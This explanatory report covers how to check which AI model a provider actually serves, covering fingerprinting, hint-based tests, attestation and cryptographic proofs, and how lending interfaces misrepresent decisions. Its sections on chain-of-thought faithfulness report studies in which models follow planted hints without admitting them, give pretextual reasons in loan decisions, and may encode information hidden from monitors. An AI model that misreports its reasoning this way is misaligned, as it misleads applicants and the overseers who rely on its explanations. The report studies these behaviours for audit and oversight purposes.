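The simplest method is to ask the model what it is. Models often identify their family and developer correctly, but when Cai and colleagues asked about size or precision, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. A provider can also use a system prompt to give a model a false identity. When the researchers used one to tell three models from other developers that they were Meta's Llama, the models often repeated the claim.

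Different models have different writing styles, and a text classifier can learn to recognise them. Earlier work had reached about 98% accuracy in telling unrelated models apart and about 80% for larger and smaller models of the same series. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantized versions, using 10,000 training texts for each version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as random guessing.

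Benchmark scores don't help much in detecting quantization either, as the two Llama scores show. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. The auditor can't rely on switching off the randomness and looking for identical text either. When the researchers tried this with 100 prompts, no commercial service's output ever fully matched that of their own copy of the same model, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

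Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a statistical comparison of the answers in 2024. In the version that Cai and colleagues used, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

(average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

If two answers from the same set agree at 20 positions on average, and two answers from different sets agree at 14, the result is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. It should be near zero if both sets came from the same model. To check whether chance could explain a result of 12, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two new sets and counts how often the result is at least 12.

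This test detected quantization of the smaller model less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the quantized version. It did better on larger models, but when only 20% of the answers were substitutes, it flagged the service no more often than it would flag an honest one. It also found large differences between reputable hosts of the same model, so an honest company could fail the test.

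Token probabilities are the strongest software-based evidence that Cai and colleagues found. Before choosing each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible one, and some providers return part of that list. Quantization or a small version change shifts the probabilities, but different chips and software also shift them slightly. The auditor needs its own copy of the model to know what the probabilities should be, which rules out models whose developers keep the parameters secret. In March 2025, OpenAI returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic returned none. Any provider that fears an audit can stop returning them.

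### The audit of 24 endpoints

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for model substitution among shadow APIs, where it seemed likely. These services use their own accounts to sell access to well-known models in countries where the developers don't offer it, and they don't document where requests go. The study excluded services such as OpenRouter that disclose their routing. It found 17 shadow services in the code of 187 academic papers, then audited three popular ones between September and December 2025. The audit covered eight models from each service, for a total of 24 endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests).

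LLMmap is a program that identifies a model by sending it a fixed set of questions and finding the closest match to its answers in a database of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints tested with it (45.83%), the closest match was not the named model. At three more, the closest match was the named model, but the answers were unusually far from those of the official service.

In a separate check on six endpoints whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. That rate implies about one false alarm in 24, so errors in the method are very unlikely to explain all 11 failures. But LLMmap may not have identified the right replacements. Two services' "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on hard competition mathematics. A model that small would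 be expected to do far worse. In four other failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the named one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and replacing a small model with a large one is unlikely to save money.

In the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions from a medical exam correctly through Google's official service, but only about 37% through each of the three shadow services. The fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three endpoints, so the drop is not evidence of substitution. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but have not confirmed, that the sellers used the real model and switched off or reduced the extended reasoning it does before answering, which costs more. A hospital that relied on fingerprints alone would have found nothing wrong at two of the endpoints. At the third, the answers were unusually far from those of the official service, but the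 hospital could not have worked out from this how much accuracy it was losing.

The revised version of the paper distinguishes three findings that are easy to confuse. Different behaviour, as in the medical test, shows only that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official service. A fingerprint that matches another specific model is evidence of substitution. If the seller also charges for the named model, the researchers call this a deceptive model claim, meaning that the claim doesn't match the evidence. This doesn't prove that the seller intended to deceive, because a supplier may have deceived the seller.

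Fingerprints are still worth taking because they can reveal a substitution that test questions miss. The fingerprint of one endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen scored 42.9% and the official GPT-4o-mini 44.6%, so a customer testing with such questions would probably not have noticed. The gap was larger on competition mathematics, where Qwen scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini 14.4%.

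These results cover three services over a few months, and Zhang and colleagues don't extend them to the other 14. A lender that contracts directly with a model's developer is in a much better position than a customer of an anonymous reseller. Paying more is not a safeguard, because an endpoint's price did not predict how far its accuracy fell.

### When only some answers come from another model

A provider can save money with less risk by replacing only a fraction of the answers. If it does so for 5% of requests at random, the probability that a sample of 50 contains at least one substitute is

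1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

Even when a sample includes answers from the substitute model, the auditor still has to recognise them, and nothing marks them. If 5% of answers come from the substitute, a sample of 50 contains only 2.5 of them on average. A test that compares averages works poorly here, because 5% substitution shrinks every difference between the two models to a twentieth of its full size. To detect a difference 20 times smaller, such a test typically needs about 400 times as many answers.

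The provider may also choose which requests to answer with a different model. If it recognises the auditor's questions and answers those with the named model, the auditor can't use the sample to judge which model ordinary customers get. Even if an estimate that 5% of answers come from another model is exactly right, the refused applicant can't tell from it whether hers was one of them.

### Detection methods from 2026

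Miao and colleagues' test, from October 2026, relies on models being bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number, one model might return 7 in 40 of 50 attempts and another in 15. The auditor asks five such questions, about letters, numbers or colours, 50 times each, then compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers to each question from a trusted source and combines the five results into one.

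The researchers tried this on 240 pairs of named and substituted models, with every answer coming from the substitute. For the four named models they examined more closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of those models costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-time cost of up to 96 cents for the stored answers.

The 99.5% average is a much better measure of how well the test detects substitutes than of how often it raises false alarms. Only one in 16 of the cases involved an honest service, so the average would stay above 99.5% even if the test wrongly flagged 5% of honest services, the rate the researchers set. In further experiments, the test flagged some models as substitutes when only their settings had changed slightly. A provider could also easily recognise such odd questions. If a reseller has declared a fallback model, the same method can estimate how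 often the reseller uses it, so a lender could check that part of a contract.

*AgentProv* (2026) states the problem with settings more strongly, saying that a provider's system prompt can make text-based tests flag an honest service. It looks instead at which tools a model selects when acting as an agent, and reports that it rejected all 630 substitutions it tried. *KBF* (2026), which compares models on facts at the edge of their knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money and flagged none of 16 honest endpoints. With a sample that small, a test that wrongly flags 10% of honest endpoints would still flag none about one time in five.

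Mei and colleagues deal with both honest settings and partial substitution. Their auditor runs its own copy of the named model and measures how surprising that model finds each answer. For each token, s is the actual surprise (a token with a low probability has a high s), H is the surprise the model would expect on average at that point, and σ² is its variance. The score of an answer is

z = Σ(s − H) ÷ √(Σσ²).

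When an honest service changes its settings, the scores of all the answers tend to shift together. The auditor removes most of this shift by finding the temperature at which the scores average zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the service only if this count is higher than an honest service would normally produce. To set this limit, the researchers ran each named model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations.

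False-alarm rates were at most 6.9% on 26 commercial endpoints that served the model they named. Detection depended heavily on which model replaced the named one. The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, under the provider's ordinary settings.

| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another family) | 94% | 100% | 100% |
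| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (a related model) | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (a smaller sibling) | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous version, outside host) | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous version, developer's own host) | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are the same model on different companies' computers, so the host's settings can hide a substitution almost completely. For a lender, the previous version is also the most likely substitute, since a provider may be slow to upgrade some of its servers. The method did not flag some heavily quantized models when their answers were short, and in 79% to 99% of audits it flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt. The method needs the model's parameters, so nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could use it on those companies' closed models.

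If the provider cooperates, an auditor can train each model in advance to produce text that identifies it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with the short reasoning summaries that some services display beside their answers. The auditor chooses a secret list of tokens for each model, about 30% of its vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often in its summaries. The auditor later counts these tokens to check whether another model has been substituted. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the method detected an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject, and 87.4% for the hardest pair of models.

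The planted signal did not reliably reveal quantization. For the smallest model, the test caught an 8-bit version only 4% to 45% of the time. Rewriting the summaries cut detection to 79% on average, and a substitute trained to imitate the summaries passed the test up to 63% of the time. A provider could also have the named model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer, which better statistics can't detect.

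### Attestation by hardware

All the methods so far infer which model is running from its behaviour. In attestation, a chip instead signs evidence that particular software, including a particular model, was running when the answer was produced. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and publishes the information others need to check the chip's signatures.

1. The provider loads the software and the model's parameters into a protected part of the processor, which its own staff can't read or change.
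2. The hardware, or software it has already checked, calculates a hash of everything loaded. A hash is a short number that changes completely if even one parameter changes.
3. The lender sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the hash and the number together. The random number shows that the signature isn't a recording of an earlier one.
4. The lender checks the signature and compares the hash with the one an auditor recorded when testing the model.
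5. The lender sends the application over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so the answer has to come from there.

In 2025, Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows a service, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip. The protected service produced 2.9% less text per second than the unprotected one when handling 64 requests at once, and 15.4% less when handling a single request. Busy commercial services are closer to the 64-request case, so lost speed is probably not what keeps providers from offering attestation.

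With attestation, the lender has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Anyone who extracted a signing key could sign a false hash. To interpret the hash, the lender also needs software that outsiders can inspect and a reliable record of which hash belongs to which model. The developer can publish a hash without revealing the parameters, so attestation also works for closed models, but the provider has to offer it.

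### Proofs of the computation

A cryptographic proof does not depend on trusting a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, which is a kind of hash. For the points model, it would commit to 500, 2, 2, 1 and 4, and could not later pretend that the last number had been 3. (Anyone could guess five such small numbers and check them against a plain hash, so a commitment that has to hide them includes random data as well.)

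*NanoZK* (2026) shows the next steps. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. The provider runs the model and publishes a hash of every layer's output, then produces a separate proof for each layer that it calculated its output correctly from its input and the committed parameters. The customer's software accepts the answer only after checking that the commitment belongs to the announced model, that every proof is valid and that each layer's output matches the next layer's input.

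Checking a proof can be faster than repeating the original calculation because two different polynomials of degree 3 can have the same value at no more than three points. If a provider's false result corresponds to the wrong polynomial, testing that polynomial at one point chosen at random from an enormous range will almost certainly expose the error. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a method of this kind, with about 2^124 possible points, to reduce one claim about billions of multiplications to a few claims about values at random points.

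A zero-knowledge proof shows the customer that the calculation was right without revealing anything about the secret parameters. Solberg's system lacks this property, so it suits open models. With a closed model, customers who collected about 20,000 proofs could work out the parameters. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with his own, hides the parameters but can safely prove only a limited number of batches with one commitment. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without that limit, in which each proof uses fresh random data to mask the values that depend on the parameters.

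The computing resources needed for a proof have fallen quickly, although the systems in the table produced proofs for different amounts of text on different hardware. The figures for the spot check and for zkLLM (published in 2024) come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | Model | Time to make a proof | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides parameters |
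|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion, with 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Not given by Solberg | Yes |
| Spot check | Same test as zkLLM | Milliseconds | 3.4 MB | 0.012 s | Reveals a few |

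The spot check is much faster because it tests a sample of the calculation. Its proof contains only the recorded values along a path through the network and the parameters that connect them. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a similarly lightweight scheme that added about 1% to the running time of a model with 13 billion parameters.

Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Generating the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer, which would be too slow for a chatbot but acceptable for a loan decision. A lender with 10,000 applications a month would pay about $640 and need about 257 hours on one graphics processor to generate a proof for each decision. Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, the company behind the system, but has published the code and measurement scripts so others can check these numbers.

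Solberg's proof applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary arithmetic on graphics processors gives slightly different results from run to run. When both versions always pick the most likely token, they agree at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. A lender would have to test the whole-number version, because the proof doesn't cover the original. The proof covers the entire reply, including the random choices. Those choices depend on a number supplied by the customer, so the provider can't generate several answers and pick one. FlashProve's default proof covers only one token, and a reply that the provider has cut short passes as a shorter reply.

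Attestation and proofs can both tie an answer to a model, but neither checks whether the model is sound or the prompt is accurate. If the prompt says that the applicant last missed a payment 36 months ago when it was actually 48, a valid proof shows only that the named model correctly processed the wrong number. A model with a backdoor or a bias against recent movers also has a valid hash, so checking the hash doesn't reveal the flaw.

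Until providers offer either, a lender that rents a closed model can only test its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues, who audited the shadow services, recommend repeating a few short probes every day or every few thousand requests, and keeping the raw answers along with the endpoint's address and the model identifier. A lender could add a fixed set of invented loan applications and compare the recommendations with those from its original tests. This would reveal many changes, including legitimate upgrades that the provider didn't announce, but it would miss a wrong model supplied from the first day, because the original tests would have been run on that model too.

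## When does the interface misrepresent the decision behind it?

Even when there is proof that the named model produced her score of 572, the applicant sees only a letter and the employee sees only a screen. An interface misrepresents a decision when it leads people to believe something false about the system, whether or not anyone intended it. The table gives an invented lending example of each of the four main kinds of misrepresentation.

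| Kind of misrepresentation | What the person reads | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons that were not the real ones | "Short time at current address" | The model relied mostly on the applicant's postcode |
| A score that looks too certain | "High risk" | 89 of 100 people with this score would repay |
| An omitted limit or alternative | "We cannot offer you a loan" | Paying off a little debt would have been enough |
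| Human review without substance | "A member of staff reviewed your application" | An employee clicked "confirm" after ten seconds |

### Two sets of true reasons for one refusal

A feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. For the points model, this requires only subtraction, but the result depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Compared with people who scored at or just above 580, she lost 16 points on missed payments and 4 on residence, so the lender gave those two reasons.

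Suppose the lender had compared her with everyone it approved, and those borrowers averaged 110 points for income, −50 for debt, 54 for time since a missed payment and 20 for residence. She would fall short by 26 points on income, 18 on missed payments, 10 on debt and 8 on residence. Her income, which was slightly better than average in the first comparison, is now the main reason for the refusal. Both calculations are correct, but if the lender doesn't state in the letter which comparison it used, she may draw the wrong conclusion about what to improve.

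Complex models add another difficulty, because the effect of one input can depend on another. Suppose a model takes off 60 points when an applicant has an irregular income and has also moved recently, but nothing for either fact alone. SHAP, one of the methods that Popoola and Sheppard (2026) review in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, borrows a solution from game theory. It adds the facts in every possible order and averages the change that each one causes. The recent move changes the score by 0 if it comes first and by −60 if it comes second, so its share is

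½ × 0 + ½ × (−60) = −30.

Irregular income also gets −30. An applicant who sees these numbers will probably think a steady income would restore 30 points, but it would restore all 60.

### How a 90% accurate explanation can hide the whole gap

A surrogate explanation is a simpler model, fitted to imitate a complex one, that a deployer shows in its place. It might be a short list of rules that imitates the complex model for all applicants, or a small points-based model that imitates it only for people similar to one applicant. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same result as the complex model.

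Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. The lender shows an auditor a surrogate that approves 50 in each group. The surrogate makes the same decisions as the model, except that it refuses 10 people in group A whom the model approved and approves 10 in group B whom the model refused.

| | Model approves | Surrogate approves | Cases in which they agree |
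|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (100 people) | 60 | 50 | 90 |
| Group B (100 people) | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 180 of 200 |

The surrogate agrees with the model on 90% of applicants, but its decisions don't show the model's 20-point gap in approval rates between the groups. Fidelity could be even higher if the minority were smaller. If group B made up only a tenth of applicants, the surrogate could approve them at group A's rate by disagreeing with the model on a fifth of them, which is 2% of all applicants. Its fidelity would be 98%, and it would still show no gap.

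An auditor therefore learns little about fairness from a fidelity figure alone. Counting the model's actual approvals in each group would reveal the gap, as would checking the direction of the surrogate's errors, which all favour group B. Both checks require the model's actual decisions, so an auditor who has only the surrogate can't do either.

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) first showed that someone could do this systematically. They define fairwashing as creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. In their scenario, a group of people complains about a model's decisions and the company answers with a surrogate. They trained a complex model on each of two public datasets, then looked for simple rule lists that imitated it but had at most half its gap between groups. One dataset, used to predict who earns more than $50,000, covers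 32,561 people from the 1994 US census. The other has 6,167 records from ProPublica's Florida data on reoffending.

| Dataset | Gap in the real model | Gap in the surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (men and women) | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending (by race) | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The census result is more worrying, because a little checking would expose a surrogate that is wrong about one case in four, as in the second row. The researchers also ran an auditing tool that ranks inputs by importance. In the census data, it ranked being male as the second most important input to the real model and the least important to the surrogate.

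Explaining one decision at a time made deception easier still. Aïvodji and colleagues studied 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable prediction from the census model and whose closest matches in the data showed a gap of more than 5 points between the sexes. For each woman, they found a simple model that gave her the same prediction but showed no gap among those matches. A company could give each woman a different explanation of this kind, and she would have no reason to doubt hers unless she compared it with other people's.

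The study shows that fairwashing is possible, not that any company has done it. An honest company can also produce a misleading surrogate, because a short list of rules has to leave something out. A developer who chooses the list with the highest fidelity may not notice that it omits the part that matters most to group B.

Popoola and Sheppard's review of more than 300 publications goes further, concluding that methods applied after a model has made its decisions can't certify that the model reasons fairly. Its evidence includes work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a developer can design a discriminatory model to look fair under SHAP and similar tools. It also cites a finding that explanations tend to be less accurate for minorities, so a surrogate that matches the model well on average may match it least well for them. Popoola and Sheppard promote their own measures as part of the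 remedy, so they have some interest in showing that older ones fail. Their conclusion is also limited to the model's reasoning, and an auditor can still check outcomes, such as who got a loan.

### Why a language model's reasons may not be the real ones

A language model that writes an assessment can also write the reasons for it. An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the decision. But the model generates its explanation token by token, like any other text, and nothing in that process requires the explanation to match the calculation that produced the recommendation.

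Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a long working text, before they answer. This text should help explain the answer, since the answer can depend on it. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways the text can still misreport the reasoning. The model may already have settled on its answer and be writing a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, while the words don't describe what it computes. Or its choice of words may encode information that readers can't see.

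Training can make this misrepresentation worse. Developers often train models to produce responses that another model, called a reward model, rates highly. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used GPT-4o as a stand-in reward model to compare pairs of responses. It strongly preferred those that didn't mention what had swayed the answer. A confident justification reads better than admitting to having copied someone else's answer. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers had no access to the reward models that companies use.

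### Tests with planted hints

Researchers cannot directly read a large model's real reasons and compare them with its stated ones, so they plant a reason and check whether the model reports it. Chua and Evans gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept only the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. A second model then judged whether the chain of thought said that the hint had influenced the answer, rather than just repeating the hint.

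| Hint | Share of switches in which the reasoning credited the hint: Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek reasoning models | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47%, 68%, 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 16%, 47%, 34% | 2% |
| A black square beside one option | 17%, 35%, 25% | 3% |
| "Are you sure?" from the user | Near 0% | Near 0% |

DeepSeek's reasoning model credited the professor in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for its ordinary model. Reasoning models did much better, but they still left out the decisive hint about as often as they mentioned it, or more often. These figures slightly exaggerate the problem, because the hint didn't cause every switch. Models changed their answers 10% to 30% of the time when they saw a hint, but they also did so 1% to 5% of the time for no particular reason.

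In later tests, newer models ranged from bad to fairly good. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best, and this rate depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

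Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. He takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A keyword count can't establish that, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Whatever the cause, a lender's employee who sees only the final answer is unlikely to learn what influenced it.

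In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each on 60 questions it could answer correctly without help. They planted a hint to a wrong answer in data surrounding each question. Every model gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint more often than it would have chosen that answer by itself. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points to 38, the figure for GPT-5.5. Most of this unacknowledged copying disappeared when the model had to calculate the hinted answer. Instead, the model either showed the calculation in its chain of thought or ignored the hint.

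That is reassuring for anyone watching for elaborate misbehaviour, which takes planning, but less so for lending. A first name or a postcode can influence a decision without any calculation, so it is more like the simple hints than the difficult ones.

Where the information comes from also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 openly available models evidence of a user's views, such as political leanings. When the models tailored their answers to these views, all 15 said so less often if the evidence came from a tool, such as an email search, than if it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. This matters for a lender's model, which gets most of its information from retrieved documents.

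### The same debt ratio, described two ways

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested loan decisions using 2,500 invented applications, each in two versions that differed in only one detail. The researchers compared the decisions for the two versions and checked whether the model had mentioned that detail in its reasoning.

One such detail was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. In one pair, the model refused the first version, citing the debt-to-income ratio. It approved the second, which had the same ratio, on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Each assessment looks sensible by itself, and the employee would see only one of them.

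The imbalance between changes in one direction and the other was far too large to be due to chance, which would produce about as many of each. Some individual decisions may still have changed by chance, and in those the model was right not to mention religion.

There is also evidence that models' explanations are worth having. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's next decision. They had 18 models make judgements such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient, with and without its explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

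(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the score is 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 20%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, so they contained some information that other models could not supply.

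Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not intervening, but swerved when the sexes were reversed.

A lender could use such explanations as leads, but it shouldn't give them as the reasons in a refusal letter. It also can't rely on the developer to have established whether the explanations are faithful. According to Davies and Bearman, neither OpenAI, Anthropic nor Google DeepMind publishes results from a full set of faithfulness tests, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions the existing tests, partly because a model can give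 different answers and different explanations when asked the same thing twice.

### Scores that look more certain than they are

Suppose the lender's screen also shows each applicant's estimated chance of repaying. These estimates are calibrated if they match what happens: of the people marked 80%, 80% repay, and of those marked 90%, 90% do. In symbols,

P(repays | screen shows p) = p for every value of p.

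Anyone with enough past cases can check whether the number on the screen is calibrated by grouping the cases by that number and counting how often the predicted outcome happened in each group. A calibrated number may still not be useful. If 90% of all borrowers repay, a screen that shows 90% for everybody is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the lender choose between them.

A display can also give a false impression of a calibrated estimate. Suppose 89% of people who score 572 would repay, and the lender needs 90% to cover its losses. Refusing an applicant with that score is then a reasonable business decision, though a close one. If the screen shows "High risk" in red, the employee will probably think the applicant is likely to default, although 89 of 100 people with that score would repay. Someone with a score of 450 and an even chance of repaying would get the same label.

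"Refuse (confidence 99%)" is worse because it is ambiguous. The 99% may be the confidence that her score is below the threshold, which is only a matter of arithmetic. An employee could easily read it as her chance of defaulting, which is actually 11%.

Decimal places also create false certainty. If the estimate comes from 100 past borrowers with her score, of whom 89 repaid, the usual margin of error runs from about 83% to 95%. A screen that shows "89.0%" hides the fact that the true figure could easily be above the 90% the lender requires. That margin also doesn't account for wrong inputs. If her last missed payment was 48 months ago instead of 36, the estimate is for someone with a different payment history.

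A language model's prose may also include a confidence percentage or a word such as "clearly". The model can write "90% confident" without having calculated anything, so the lender has to check these expressions against outcomes like any other estimate.

### What the letter and the screen leave out

The applicant's letter gives two reasons, missed payments and length of residence, that only time can change, so she might conclude that she has to wait for years. But she was only 8 points short, and either paying off a little debt or going eight more months without a missed payment would have been enough. Every sentence in the letter is true, but it still leaves her with the wrong idea of her position.

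The employee's screen can also omit information, such as the fact that the lender hardly tested the model on people who had moved recently. Omissions are hard to notice because the remaining text looks complete. In the experiment with planted memory notes described earlier, almost none of the answers that lacked a critical warning gave any sign that it was missing.

In the bar-exam experiment, the people who saw the most information trusted a discriminatory model most, so showing everything doesn't solve the problem. An interface should instead include the facts that would change what the reader does next. By that test, the letter should include the 8-point shortfall but not a chart of the model's overall accuracy.

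### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Misleading screens do more harm when employees miss the errors, and automation bias makes this more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch. Those without experience of AI switched to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time when it came with an explanation in words. Those with experience switched to wrong suggestions most often when they saw bar charts, at 59.0%. When participants had chosen wrongly and the AI was right, only about half switched.

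*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. The rate of automation bias was only 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The automation bias rates count only cases where people acted on bad advice, so they exclude problems people missed because the AI didn't flag them.

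The choice of participants probably explains part of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that did used online crowdworkers with no stake in the outcome. A loan officer is an expert on her own task, but she may be nearly as hurried as a crowdworker. The effort required also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

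Explanations have not reliably solved this problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people relied on an AI appropriately, meaning they followed it when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. They did so in 61.8% of cases when they saw only its overall advice, 63.9% when they also saw an explanation, and 66.9% when they saw an explanation and separate advice for each kind of input. The rate rose because people with more information followed the AI more often, not because they were better at telling good advice from bad.

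Following an AI more often, regardless of whether it is right, can raise a person's score for appropriate reliance. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI is right in 75 of 100 cases. Someone who follows it 80% of the time, regardless of quality, accepts 60 correct recommendations and rejects 5 wrong ones, so her reliance is appropriate in 65 cases. If she follows it 90% of the time, her score rises to 67.5 + 2.5 = 70, but she catches half as many errors. Applicants with a wrong record at the credit bureau depend on her catching those errors.

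According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces it. The lender could apply both findings by showing each of the four numbers beside the document it came from, and revealing the score only after the employee has recorded her own view. Lenders might not want to do this, presumably because it would take longer.

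### When human review is only a claim

Suppose the lender tells every refused applicant that a member of staff reviewed the decision. If one employee confirms 200 decisions in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each, which is enough time to read a screen but not to compare a bank statement with an application form. The lender's log will show that she confirmed each decision, but an applicant would understand "reviewed" to mean more than that.

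A review is meaningful only if the reviewer can see evidence beyond the recommendation, has time to examine it and is free to disagree. Even then, it may change little, as the hospital study found when doctors had the final say.

If an employee reverses 1 of the model's recommendations in 100, she may be confirming the rest without reading them, or the model may be right 99% of the time. The lender can't tell which from the number of reversals alone, but it can test her review by mixing in, say, 50 old applications with recommendations it knows to be wrong and 50 with correct ones. If she reverses 40 of the wrong ones and 2 of the correct ones, the review is working. If she reverses 5 of each, the review adds nothing, and the sentence in the letter is misleading even if the lender believes it.

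### Would a readable model solve the problem?

Some researchers think deployers should avoid most of these difficulties by using models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or the points model in the running example. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2018 that developers should stop explaining black-box models, whose workings people can't follow, and use interpretable ones for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that agreed with a black box in every case would be an exact copy that could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, as the surrogate was for 20 of the 200 applicants. Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data are a table of meaningful facts.

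Others, including Popoola and Sheppard, think the conflict between fairness, accuracy and explainability is deep and that better engineering won't remove it. A lender doesn't need to settle this in general, because it can train both kinds of model on its own data and compare them. If the complex model judges 91% of 10,000 applicants correctly and the more readable points model 90%, the points model makes 100 more mistakes. Some of those mistakes would be refusals of people who would have repaid. The lender has to weigh them against the benefit of being able to check every decision.

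Readable models also stop being readable as they grow. Anyone can follow 4 factors, but nobody can keep track of 300, even though the arithmetic is just as simple. And a points model can't read an X-ray or an employer's letter. For the letter, the lender could use the compromise mentioned earlier, in which a language model only copies out the numbers and the points model decides.

A more basic objection is that a readable model can still be bad. The points model gives 4 points for each year at the same address, which may be unfair to recent immigrants. The bureau's wrong date would also have led it to refuse the application as reliably as any black box. Readability helps people notice the possible unfairness but not the wrong date, because that mistake is in the data.

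The case for a readable model is strong when a loan is decided on four numbers, because they contain little that only a more complex model could use. The lender could still choose a misleading comparison when it writes the letter, but an auditor who has the model's points and the applicant's four numbers can recompute the reasons in a few minutes.

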